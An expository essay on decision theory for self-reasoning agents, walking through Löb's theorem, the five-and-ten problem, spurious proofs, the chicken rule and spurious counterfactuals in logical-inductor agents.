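# Whether puzzles about self-reasoning agents survive the move from proofs to probabilities

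## Two ways for an agent to reason about itself

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given its beliefs and goals. Most of the theory places the agent outside the situation, so that the agent supplies an action and the world returns a result. During the 2010s, a small research literature, much of it from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, developed around agents that are part of the situation. These agents are computer programs that may know their own source code and have to reason about themselves as well as the rest of the world.

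In the early formal models, a proof-based agent searches for mathematical proofs of the form "if I do this, I get that" and takes the action with the best proven result. These agents behaved strangely. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill can end up taking the five because of a valid proof. The Löbian obstacle is the finding that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that a successor using the same proof system is sound, so it seems unable to trust even a copy of itself. In Troll Bridge, an agent proves that crossing a bridge would end badly and so doesn't cross, for what looks like a bad reason.

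All three puzzles rest on Löb's theorem, a result in logic about proofs. Real reasoners mostly work with degrees of confidence, so the puzzles might come from the choice of formalism, and an agent that uses probabilities might avoid them. We can check this by redoing each argument with probabilities in place of proofs, which requires some background on both kinds of reasoner.

### Asking what follows from one's own choice

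*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can run through possible inputs in his head until he finds the one that scores best, and nothing in the game depends on how he thinks. Emmy is part of the world she wants to improve, and her action is another fact about that world. She has no function to feed inputs into, so to compare two actions she must ask what would follow from each, although she will take only one.

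Suppose Emmy is a deterministic program whose code makes her take the ten-dollar bill. What would have happened if she had taken the five?

The ordinary "if … then" doesn't help, because logicians count "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false. Emmy does not take the five, so "if Emmy takes the five, she gets X dollars" is true whether X is five, zero or a million. Once Emmy can prove that she takes the ten, she can prove all of these sentences too.

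Conditional probability fails differently. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If Emmy is certain that she will not take the five, the probability of any outcome given that she takes it is 0/0, which is undefined.

Emmy needs a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if she took a given action, including one she will not take. But she is a deterministic program, so her output is a mathematical consequence of her code. If her code makes her take the ten, "Emmy takes the five" is as impossible as a wrong sum. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover such impossibilities.

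People take the ten dollars and can easily say what the five would have brought. Part of the reason is that an onlooker describes the problem with the agent's place left blank, then imagines different agents filling it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this already divides the world into the agent and everything else. Making that division is most of the difficulty, and an agent inside the world cannot see it. They take the possibility of self-knowledge as a sign that nobody has a good account of what an action's consequences are, even when everything else about the situation is known, rather than as a warning that clever machines will predict themselves and freeze.

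### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Because one can encode programs and proofs as numbers, PA can also express claims about them, such as that a certain program outputs 5 or that a certain string of symbols is a valid proof.

For any sentence P, there is an arithmetical sentence, written □P, which states that some number encodes a proof of P from the axioms of PA. This sentence is the counterpart in PA's language of "PA proves P", which is a statement we make about PA from outside.

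P and □P are different claims. If P is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, then □P is the claim that the conjecture has a proof in PA, which is a finite string. Anyone who trusts PA will accept that if such a proof exists, the conjecture is true. But PA itself does not in general prove □P → P. Its axioms hold both of the ordinary numbers and of larger structures with extra "nonstandard" numbers, and a nonstandard number can satisfy the formula for "encodes a proof of P" when no real proof exists.

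Löb's theorem, from 1955, fixes exactly how far PA can go:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

So PA can prove □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P is true") only for sentences P that it proves anyway. This may seem backwards, because □P → P looks like a modest statement of trust, yet the theorem derives P from it. The Open Logic Project, an open logic textbook, motivates the proof with a bogus argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose X is true. Then what X states holds, and Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is X itself, so X is true and Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" throughout turns this argument into a proof of the theorem.

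The proof needs three facts about the box, which the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* traces to Hilbert and Bernays in 1939, with later streamlining by Löb:

- (a) If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- (b) PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (c) PA proves □A → □□A.

It also needs the diagonal lemma, the standard tool for building sentences that refer to themselves. Assume that PA proves □P → P. Then:

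1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence Ψ for which PA proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). In words, Ψ reads "if this sentence is provable, then P".
2. PA therefore proves Ψ → (□Ψ → P). By (a) and (b), PA proves □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P), and by (b) again it proves □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P).
3. By (c), PA proves □Ψ → □□Ψ. Together with step 2 this gives □Ψ → □P.
4. The assumption □P → P extends the chain, so PA proves □Ψ → P.
5. That is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1, so PA proves Ψ.
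6. By (a), PA proves □Ψ.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give P.

Only step 4 uses the assumption. The earlier steps hold for any P, and *Löb's Lemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, strengthens their result by showing that PA proves □Ψ holds exactly when □P does. The post's intuition is that Ψ has hardly any content apart from the P at its end. PA can also carry out the whole argument about itself, which gives the version Demski and Garrabrant use, □(□P → P) → □P.

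Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which says that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that statement, it also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's, and *A Proof of Löb's Theorem using Computability Theory* treats it as a variant of Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add "not P" to the axioms. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove P, which is the same as proving that PA together with "not P" is consistent. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which is only possible if PA proves P. *Löb's theorem and computer programs* describes the two theorems as equivalent.

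The most important effect for agents is that some sentences make themselves true. Let H be the sentence "this sentence is provable". PA proves □H → H by the construction of H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H. A proof-based agent routinely produces similar sentences, because its actions depend on what is provable and also affect what is provable about the world. Designers can try to interrupt this loop, for instance with the chicken rule (if the agent proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action at once), but the loop exists in any agent that waits for a proof and then acts on it.

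### Uncertainty about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet worked out. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. The digit is fixed, and a long enough computation would find it, but most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one tenth.

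*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you can't work it out by thinking. But the program might instead compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, which you could work out but haven't yet.

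Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7" as a matter of arithmetic, so a reasoner who obeys this law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the probability that it is a 7 must be zero by the same reasoning. Yuan gives a more general version, in which a coherent assignment of probabilities over PA corresponds to a probability distribution over the structures that satisfy PA's axioms, and every theorem holds in all of those structures. This property is called logical omniscience. It is a strange thing to assume of any reasoner, and it is worse for one that reasons about itself, because an omniscient agent that knows its own code knows its own action with certainty, and the 0/0 returns.

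An agent also can't rely on approximate beliefs that it updates on each new theorem. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so a computable prior contains no correct hypothesis to converge on. As the agent updates on more proofs, its beliefs can swing wildly and never settle.

The classic argument for the laws of probability is that a reasoner who breaks them is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Avoiding every Dutch book is far too strict a standard for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows just one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can guarantee a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar betting standard but limit the bookmaker. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), an abridged version of their paper, offers the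 result as a partial solution.

### How a logical inductor works

The set-up starts with a slow theorem-prover. By day n, it has produced a finite list of theorems, such as every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A market runs alongside it and each day sets a price between zero and one dollar for every sentence in the language. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

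Traders then bet against the prices. A trader is a program that outputs a strategy each day, specifying how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell as a function of the prices up to that day. The program must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with n.

Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper bound, which means the trader makes unlimited profit at limited risk. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

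In a simple example of failure from *Logical Induction*, a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem-prover outputs "1 + 1 = 2", the trader is down another 50 cents each day. After that, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. So a logical inductor cannot keep that price forever.

For digits of π, the right price is between 0 and 1. Let sentence n state that a very remote digit of π is a 7, with the position growing so fast in n that nobody can compute the digit in time. Suppose the market keeps offering these sentences at 5 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the theorem-prover to settle it, and then buy another. About one share in ten will pay a dollar, so the trader gains about 5 cents a share on average with a small stake. If the price stays at 20 cents, the trader can sell instead.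 Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of sentence n on day n converges to 10 cents, provided no efficient method picks out sentences that are likelier to be true than the rest. The price of each sentence eventually goes to 0 or 1, once the theorem-prover reaches it.

The prices can also rise before the proofs are found. Take a list of theorems that is easy to write down but whose proofs get longer and longer, such as "this program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" for a program that always does so but takes a very long time to run. As n grows, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one dollar, no matter how much later its proof is found.

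It isn't obvious that such prices exist, since prices and trades depend on each other. For example, if a trader buys the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when it costs less than 50 cents and sells it otherwise, there is no price at which trading stops. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out by requiring each strategy to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price makes only a small change in the trade. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

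The algorithm lists all the efficient traders and makes copies of each, with budgets of one dollar, two dollars and so on. It combines the copies into one large trader, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader k that has budget b. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the large one could too. On day n, the algorithm uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem (a continuous map from a solid cube to itself maps some point to itself) to find prices at which the large trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Its gains over all days come to less than a dollar, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

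Nearly all of this result's guarantees concern what happens eventually, and that limitation matters for the puzzles. One could replace all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with zero and it would still meet the criterion. No computable bound exists on how long the prices of theorems take to get close to one dollar, because such a bound would let one decide which sentences are provable. In the limit, a logical inductor gives probability 1 to what PA proves and 0 to what PA refutes, but on a given day it may not.

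A logical inductor produces beliefs, including beliefs about its own later prices and about the consistency of PA, but it does not choose anything. Someone who wants an agent has to add a rule for acting on those beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how well a logical inductor handles the question that gave Emmy trouble. Their list of properties that a good reasoner should have includes giving sensible answers about impossible situations, such as what would happen if a deterministic program gave a different output. They call this case "interesting but unclear".

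### From beliefs to choices

The usual rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ in which probabilities they use to calculate expected utility. EDT uses conditional probabilities, so the expected utility of action a is the sum, over possible utilities u, of u × P(utility is u | the agent does a). CDT replaces the conditional probability with a separate notion of what the action would bring about. For an agent that reasons about its own code, that notion can be any rule that assigns results to actions, not just physical causation.

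Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and the results would be bad. The chance of going right is above zero, so the conditional probabilities are now well defined. But an EDT agent judges the right-hand path by the results it expects when its circuits are damaged, so it keeps left even if the right-hand path is better. A CDT agent could avoid this if it evaluated going right using a counterfactual in which its circuits are intact, but CDT includes no method for constructing that counterfactual, so it has to be supplied separately.

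### What it means for a puzzle to survive

Each of the three puzzles has an argument that leads to a bad conclusion, such as an agent passing up the larger bill. A puzzle survives the move to probabilities if a related argument leads to the same conclusion when the agent no longer needs proofs. A step that used a proof might now use a probability close to 1, or a conditional probability, but the agent has to go wrong for a recognisably similar reason. An agent that takes the five because it misread the bills doesn't count, since its mistake has nothing to do with self-reference.

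Some puzzles disappear in the move from proofs to probabilities. The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" resembles the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", which has no consistent truth value. But a logical inductor can price such a sentence without contradiction. Its price on the day in question converges to 50 cents, so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

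Other puzzles change form, with the same source of trouble leading to a different bad result. Emmy's difficulty with the untaken bill is an example. In logic, every conditional about the five-dollar bill is true. With probabilities and full self-knowledge, the same question yields 0/0. With a little uncertainty, it yields a definite number, but that number may reflect cosmic rays more than the value of the bill.

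Demski and Garrabrant hold that giving up logical omniscience does not remove the problem of knowing one's own action. One of their reasons is that an agent which is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often run the old proof within that 95%. This is a fair reply to the idea that a little doubt about the hardware is enough. But the example is a weaker test than it may look, because the agent is unsure only of its situation and still reasons by proof inside it. A logical inductor with a decision rule attached is a harder test, since it can act on its prices without waiting for a proof.

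## Five or ten dollars: an agent that acts on proofs

The agent in the five-and-ten problem cares only about money, and it knows both its own source code and the code of the world that pays it. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post, describes an agent that first looks for a proof that the five is worth more and takes the ten if it finds none. In pseudocode, with PA as the proof system:

```
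Agent:
    for each PA proof up to some fixed length:
        if it proves "(Agent = 5 → World = x) and (Agent = 10 → World = y)"
        for some x, y in {0, 5, 10} with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10

World:
    if Agent = 5:  return 5
    if Agent = 10: return 10
```

The arrow is the material conditional, the ordinary "if … then" of logic. Each program mentions the other, which is possible because a program can contain a full description of its own code.

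This agent takes the ten by default and switches to the five only if it finds a valid proof that the five pays more. If its search is long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the five, even though World's code pays more for the ten.

### The derivation

Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if the agent takes the ten it gets 0". For now, □S means that PA has a proof of S short enough for the agent to find.

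1. PA proves the first half of S, that taking the five yields 5, from World's code alone.
2. Suppose □S. The agent finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, and since 5 is more than 0 it takes the five. PA can check this against the agent's code, so PA proves that □S implies "the agent takes the five".
3. An agent that takes the five does not take the ten. "If the agent takes the ten it gets 0" then has a false "if" part, which makes it true.
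4. Putting these together, PA proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The proof of S is a spurious proof. It validly shows that an action leads to a bad outcome, but only because the agent never takes that action. More thinking won't help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake.

Step 5 needs some care because the ordinary form of Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, and this agent only searches up to a fixed length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for searches of limited length. An agent with a very short search would miss the proof of S and take the ten.

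### Search order and the decision rule

The agent above is lopsided, because a proof can only ever move it towards the five. A fairer agent would look for a provable payoff for each action and take the action with the higher one. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works through the argument for agents of this kind. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action it would have wanted to be committed to before making any observation. There is nothing to observe here, so that part of the theory plays no role.)

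Suppose PA proves that the fair agent takes the five. Then PA also proves that it does not take the ten, and therefore that if it takes the ten it gets 0. If the agent comes across this sentence before "if it takes the ten it gets 10", it records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five. So if PA proves that the agent takes the five, the agent takes the five. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the agent does take the five.

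The weak point in the argument is the step from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof first". Benson-Tilsen points out that this step can't always be valid, since the same argument would then also show that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent. The step works only when PA can prove enough about the order in which the agent searches, so the danger comes from this specific kind of self-knowledge.

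Trying short proofs first protects the agent from spurious proofs in the bare problem, where reading the payoffs off World's code takes only a few lines, but it isn't reliable in general. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) explains why. If World runs a long computation just before it pays out the 10, the natural proof has to go through that computation. The spurious proof never uses what World does with the ten, so it stays about as long as before and may come first. If the long computation ends in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent may pick the right bill because of a spurious proof.

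The same post, by Vladimir Slepnev on the forum LessWrong, credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem and then describes an agent that has it. A separate program searches for a proof and gives it to the agent. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The program looks for a proof of only one sentence, "Taking the five yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5." If such a proof exists, the program finds it, the agent takes the five, and the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. The agent therefore takes five dollars instead of ten even if it checks every line of the proof, so valid proofs alone don't ensure that it chooses the better action. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov remarked that the program differs from an ordinary proof search only in passing over natural proofs.

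The problem also depends on the form of the decision rule. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, attributes it to comparing actions. An agent that accepts any action it can prove will yield at least 7 relies on a single conditional, about the action it actually takes. The "if" part is therefore true, and the agent really gets the payoff. An agent that compares actions also relies on a conditional about an action it does not take, and that conditional can be true merely because its "if" part is false.

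Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best of all, but that doesn't protect them from the problem. Fallenstein describes a "meliorizer", an agent that has a fallback action and switches only when it can prove that another action is better. This is a sensible design for a cautious machine, and the agent in the pseudocode uses it, with taking the ten dollars as its fallback.

### The shorter argument from falsehood

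People often tell a shorter version of the puzzle without Löb's theorem. In one from the LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10*, the agent reasons that ten is more than five, so it will never take the five. A false statement implies anything, so taking the five implies an enormous payoff, and the agent concludes that it should take the five.

This argument is much weaker. It begins with the agent proving that it won't take the five and ends with the agent taking it, so the opening proof had a false conclusion. If the agent's proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, that opening proof can't exist. The Löbian derivation doesn't require knowing beforehand what the agent will do. It supposes only that S has a proof, Löb's theorem discharges that supposition, and the agent's action agrees with everything PA has proved. Only step 3 uses the fact that a conditional with a false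 antecedent is true.

The two arguments also differ in their spurious conditionals. The conditional makes the untaken action look wonderful in the wiki's version and worthless in the Löbian version, and only the Löbian kind can lead a sound reasoner to choose badly.

### The chicken rule

Nesov worked out a defence in 2011, before anyone had built a concrete agent that needed it. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives it in its cleanest form. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. A program can search for a proof of a sentence and stop when it finds one, so the oracle can also tell whether PA proves that sentence. The agent then does the following:

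1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. To see how it affects the spurious proof, suppose again that PA proves S, and that the rule checks the ten first. PA proves from World's code that taking the ten yields 10, while S implies that taking the ten yields 0. The payoff can't be both, so PA proves that the agent does not take the ten. The rule then makes the agent take the ten.

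So □S no longer implies that the agent takes the five, and the derivation fails at its second step. Without that step, the "if" part in step 3 is no longer false, and the derivation lacks the premise □S → S that Löb's theorem needs. As long as PA is sound, the agent can prove only the real payoffs, and it takes the ten.

The drawback is that the agent can't foresee its own choice. If PA proved that the agent takes the ten, it would also prove that the agent does not take the five. The rule would then make the agent take the five, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, it therefore proves neither statement. The code still determines the action, but PA can't prove which action it is. PA can prove conditionals such as "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10", which are all the agent needs.

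This can't be quite right for an agent without an oracle, since its run is finite and PA can prove the result by following the run step by step. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, requires only that the agent not find such a proof before it decides. Suppose the natural payoff proofs have length at most L. Combining a spurious proof no longer than L with the natural one for the same action would give a proof, a little longer than 2L, that rules the action out. If the chicken rule covers all proofs up to that length, no spurious proof can come before the natural ones. However, the designer has to know L, and a commenter pointed out that L may itself depend on how far the rule searches. Slepnev had already complained that a length limit is a "magic constant", which nobody can determine from the description of the world.

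Benson-Tilsen lists other problems with the rule. It makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. There is also no obvious way to extend the rule to an agent that uses probabilities, which is the subject of the next section. The rule also causes trouble in Troll Bridge, where the agent's behaviour in cases that never happen affects what it can prove about the actual case.

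### Starting from the best outcome

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes an agent that also has a halting oracle but has no explicit chicken rule. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in order and takes the first one that PA proves would lead to that outcome.

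With the two bills, this agent starts with the 10-dollar outcome and first checks whether PA proves that taking the five yields 10. If PA did prove this, the agent would take the five and get 5, so PA would have proved a falsehood. A sound PA therefore has no such proof. The agent then moves on to the ten, finds a proof that taking it yields 10, and takes it. It never checks whether some action yields 0.

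In general, suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action. Then PA also proves that this action leads to the best outcome on the list, since a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever its "then" part says. The agent therefore stops at the top of its list and takes either that action, which contradicts the proof, or another action that PA has also proved to give the best outcome. In the second case the agent gets the best outcome, because it actually takes the action. If PA rules out no action, the only conditionals it proves are genuine.

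Even with the oracle, an agent can take the five if it gathers one payoff per action and asks first whether the five yields 5 and whether the ten yields 0. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, the oracle would answer yes to both questions and the agent would take the five. By Löb's theorem, as before, PA does prove this, so the agent takes the five. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this type, the only search order that guarantees the best payoff in every simple world starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. He regards this as another way of playing chicken.

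Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, give an example that shows the hidden rule. The agent is a sentence of arithmetic instead of a program. A host offers it chocolate, and it says "yes" if PA proves that "yes" leads to chocolate, and "no" otherwise. Now suppose the host gives it chocolate exactly when it says "no". "If I say yes, I get chocolate" is then equivalent to "I don't say yes", so the agent says "yes" exactly when PA proves that it says "no". This is the chicken rule, even though it was not explicitly included in the agent's definition. If PA is consistent, the agent says "no" and gets the chocolate, but PA cannot prove that it says "no".

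These results suggest that the problem comes from how the decision rule treats proofs that an action leads to a bad outcome. If a spurious proof makes an action look bad, the agent avoids the action, which keeps the proof valid. A sound system can't contain a spurious proof that makes an action look good, because the agent would take the action and the proof would turn out to be wrong. An agent that looks for proofs of good outcomes first therefore avoids the problem.

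The best-first agent still has no general way to determine what would have happened under a different action. Soares and Fallenstein ask it to find the best action for a different program, one that always outputs Low. The actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program never outputs Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the result is 3. If the search considers Med before High, the agent recommends Med. The agent avoids this error when choosing its own action because it acts on its own conclusions, but the other program doesn't act on them. The agent also fails when PA can't prove what an action leads to, as in a world with real randomness.

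### Whether "if" is the problem

A common reaction is that the puzzle only shows that the material conditional is the wrong "if". People who say "if I took the ten, I would get ten dollars" don't mean something that becomes trivially true once they take the five. In forum discussions in 2021 and 2022, one commenter added that the pseudocode isn't a program for choosing the larger amount, so its failure to do so is no surprise. The reply was that people had seriously proposed agents much like this one, and that the design looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know about spurious proofs.

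The objection is right about ordinary speech, but the best-first agent uses the same material conditional and takes the ten, so the conditional can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who wants a better "if" also has to supply one. Soares and Fallenstein call the missing notion a "counterpossible", a supposition that is logically impossible. Some counterpossibles seem clear. We can imagine how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and this would still seem to make sense if someone proved that P and NP differ. But formal logic gives no reason to prefer the sensible consequences of a falsehood to the absurd ones.

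One repair is to have the agent reason about modified copies of itself. In *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, the agent considers, for each action, a copy that takes that action immediately at this one decision and is otherwise unchanged, then tries to prove which copy does best. In a forum proposal from the later discussions, the world takes the agent as an input, so the agent can substitute a version of itself that makes a given choice. Both agents get the ten dollars, because it is trivial to prove what a program with a fixed output does, and Löb's theorem plays no role.

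A commenter objected that the first proposal restores a clean boundary between the decision process and everything else. In reply to the second proposal, a commenter wrote that it is basically causal decision theory and may fail on the problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve.

The objection has force because an agent may face copies of itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs must act alike, so cooperating is better. The material conditional "if I cooperate, I get 2" follows from the two programs having the same code, so the agent doesn't have to be told where its copy is. An agent that changes only its own output and holds the other's fixed will defect. Benson-Tilsen grants that proofs about substitute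 programs would give the right answers in a world that depends only on the agent's action. He still pursues the harder question because he wants agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) proposes that the agent forget part of what it knows about itself, until each action is consistent with what it still knows. It can then consider each action without supposing anything impossible. But the agent needs a rule for what to forget, and if it forgets too much, it may no longer recognise a copy of itself.

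Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested sorting conditionals by their proofs and discarding any whose shortest proof relies on "the agent doesn't do that". Slepnev answered that someone could recreate the problem by adjusting the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. Others suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. As cousin_it explained in 2012, copies of the agent again cause difficulty. If each copy has its own source of randomness, one copy's random choice gives no information about the others. If they all share one source, the designer has already told the agent where its copies are.

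## Five or ten dollars: an agent that learns probabilities

An agent that acts on expected payoffs never waits for a proof, so it might seem safe from spurious proofs. But Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes such an agent that can go on taking the five for ever. It meets the problem afresh each day and reads its probabilities off a logical inductor. On day n it runs this rule, where E is the expected payoff according to that day's prices:

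```
Agent on day n:
    if E(payoff | Agent takes 5) > E(payoff | Agent takes 10):
        return 5
    return 10
```

Ten dollars count as a payoff of 1 and five dollars as 0.5. The vertical bar means "given that", so the agent follows evidential decision theory. Ideally, we could prove that the agent settles on the ten as n grows, but Garrabrant argues that with some logical inductors it settles on the five.

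### Bets that are called off

His argument uses conditional contracts, which are bets that are cancelled if some condition fails. Bookmakers, for example, often cancel bets on a horse that doesn't run. Here the contract is on the agent's payoff, and the condition is that the agent takes the ten. Suppose the contract costs 1 cent. The buyer receives the payoff, a full dollar, if the agent takes the ten, and gets the cent back if the agent takes the five.

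A logical inductor's market trades only ordinary shares in sentences, but a trader can build a conditional contract out of them. Suppose that an agent who takes the ten gets either ten dollars or nothing, and that the market prices "the agent takes the ten" at 2 cents and "the agent takes the ten and gets ten dollars" at 0.02 cents. The probability of getting ten dollars, given that the agent takes the ten, is then 0.02 divided by 2, or 1%. To sell one conditional contract, a trader sells one share of "the agent takes the ten and gets ten dollars" and a hundredth of a share of "the agent does not take the ten". The first sale brings in 0.02 cents and the second 0.98 cents, for a total of 1 cent.

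If the agent takes the five, the full share is worthless and the hundredth of a share costs the seller 1 cent, so the seller breaks even. If the agent takes the ten, the full share costs the seller a dollar, and the seller loses 99 cents overall. The seller therefore risks 99 cents on the agent taking the ten, which may never happen.

### One rich trader

Garrabrant takes the algorithm that produces a logical inductor and adds a trader with most of the money. In the standard algorithm from *Logical Induction*, the weighted budgets of all the ordinary traders add up to $2. A new trader with $1,000 could use the money to hold the expected payoff at 0.50 given that the agent takes the five and at 0.01 given that it takes the ten.

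Suppose the ordinary traders all know the ten is worth more than 1 cent a contract and spend their combined $2 on 200 contracts at that price. The rich trader would owe them $198 net if the agent took the ten, which it can afford, so the price stays at 1 cent. The agent compares 0.50 with 0.01 and takes the five. Everyone who traded contracts on the ten gets their money back. The contracts on the five pay out 50 cents, which is what they cost. The next morning the rich trader still has $1,000, and the same thing happens again.

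The prices still form a logical inductor after this trader is added. Exploiting a market means winning without limit, and the ordinary traders could win at most this trader's fortune plus a small amount allowed by slack in the algorithm. The argument assumes that the theorem-prover works out each day's action and payoff by the following day. If it is slower, the rich trader can use the same strategy on a sparser set of days.

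This is consistent with the guarantee that the prices of theorems approach a dollar. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets ten dollars" follows from the code of the problem, so its price rises toward a dollar. In the example, the sentence is false only if the agent takes the ten and gets nothing, which has a probability of 1.98%, so the sentence costs 98.02 cents. On some later day, the market might price "the agent takes the ten" at 0.02 cents and "the agent takes the ten and gets ten dollars" at 0.0002 cents. The theorem would then cost 99.9802 cents, but the probability of getting ten dollars given that the agent takes the ten would still be 1%. The guarantee makes the error small in absolute terms, but when the action has a tiny probability, the error can still be nearly as large as that probability.

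Another theorem in *Logical Induction* covers conditional prices, but its guarantee is empty when the agent conditions on an action it doesn't take. By this theorem, conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the axioms with that sentence added. On a day when the agent takes the five, PA refutes "the agent takes the ten", so adding that sentence makes the axioms contradictory, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the resulting prices.

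### No feedback on untaken actions

Garrabrant concludes that untaken actions are not observable, and he expects this to hold well beyond logical inductors. When a trader bets on a digit of π, the theorem-prover eventually computes the digit whatever anyone believed about it, so a trader that keeps betting wrongly goes broke. But a trader with wrong predictions about taking the ten can keep its money, because those predictions stop the agent from taking the ten, which is the only way to test them.

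The estimate of 0.01 is a spurious counterfactual, a false estimate of what an action would bring that survives because the agent never takes the action. Like the spurious proof, it leads the agent to take the five dollars. But the spurious proof follows from the agent's own code by Löb's theorem, and the sentence it proves is true, if only because its "if" part is false. The spurious estimate isn't derived from anything. It is there from the start, backed by enough money, and it is wrong about what the ten would bring. The conclusion is also weaker, because Garrabrant's construction shows at most that some logical inductors mislead the agent, whereas the proof-based agent takes the five if its search finds the spurious proof first.

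In both failures, an estimate that is too high gets tested and corrected, but one that is too low can keep the agent from testing it, as a spurious proof does. Suppose the rich trader tried to hold the five at 0.90. The agent would take the five, each contract would pay 50 cents, and the trader would lose 40 cents on every contract it had bought.

Using a different kind of conditional doesn't obviously help. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* gives the traders a possible action as an input, so the market produces separate beliefs for each action. The agent then never has to divide by the small probability of taking the ten. But the traders are still scored only on their predictions for the action the agent actually took, and Benson-Tilsen expects that this scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" too.

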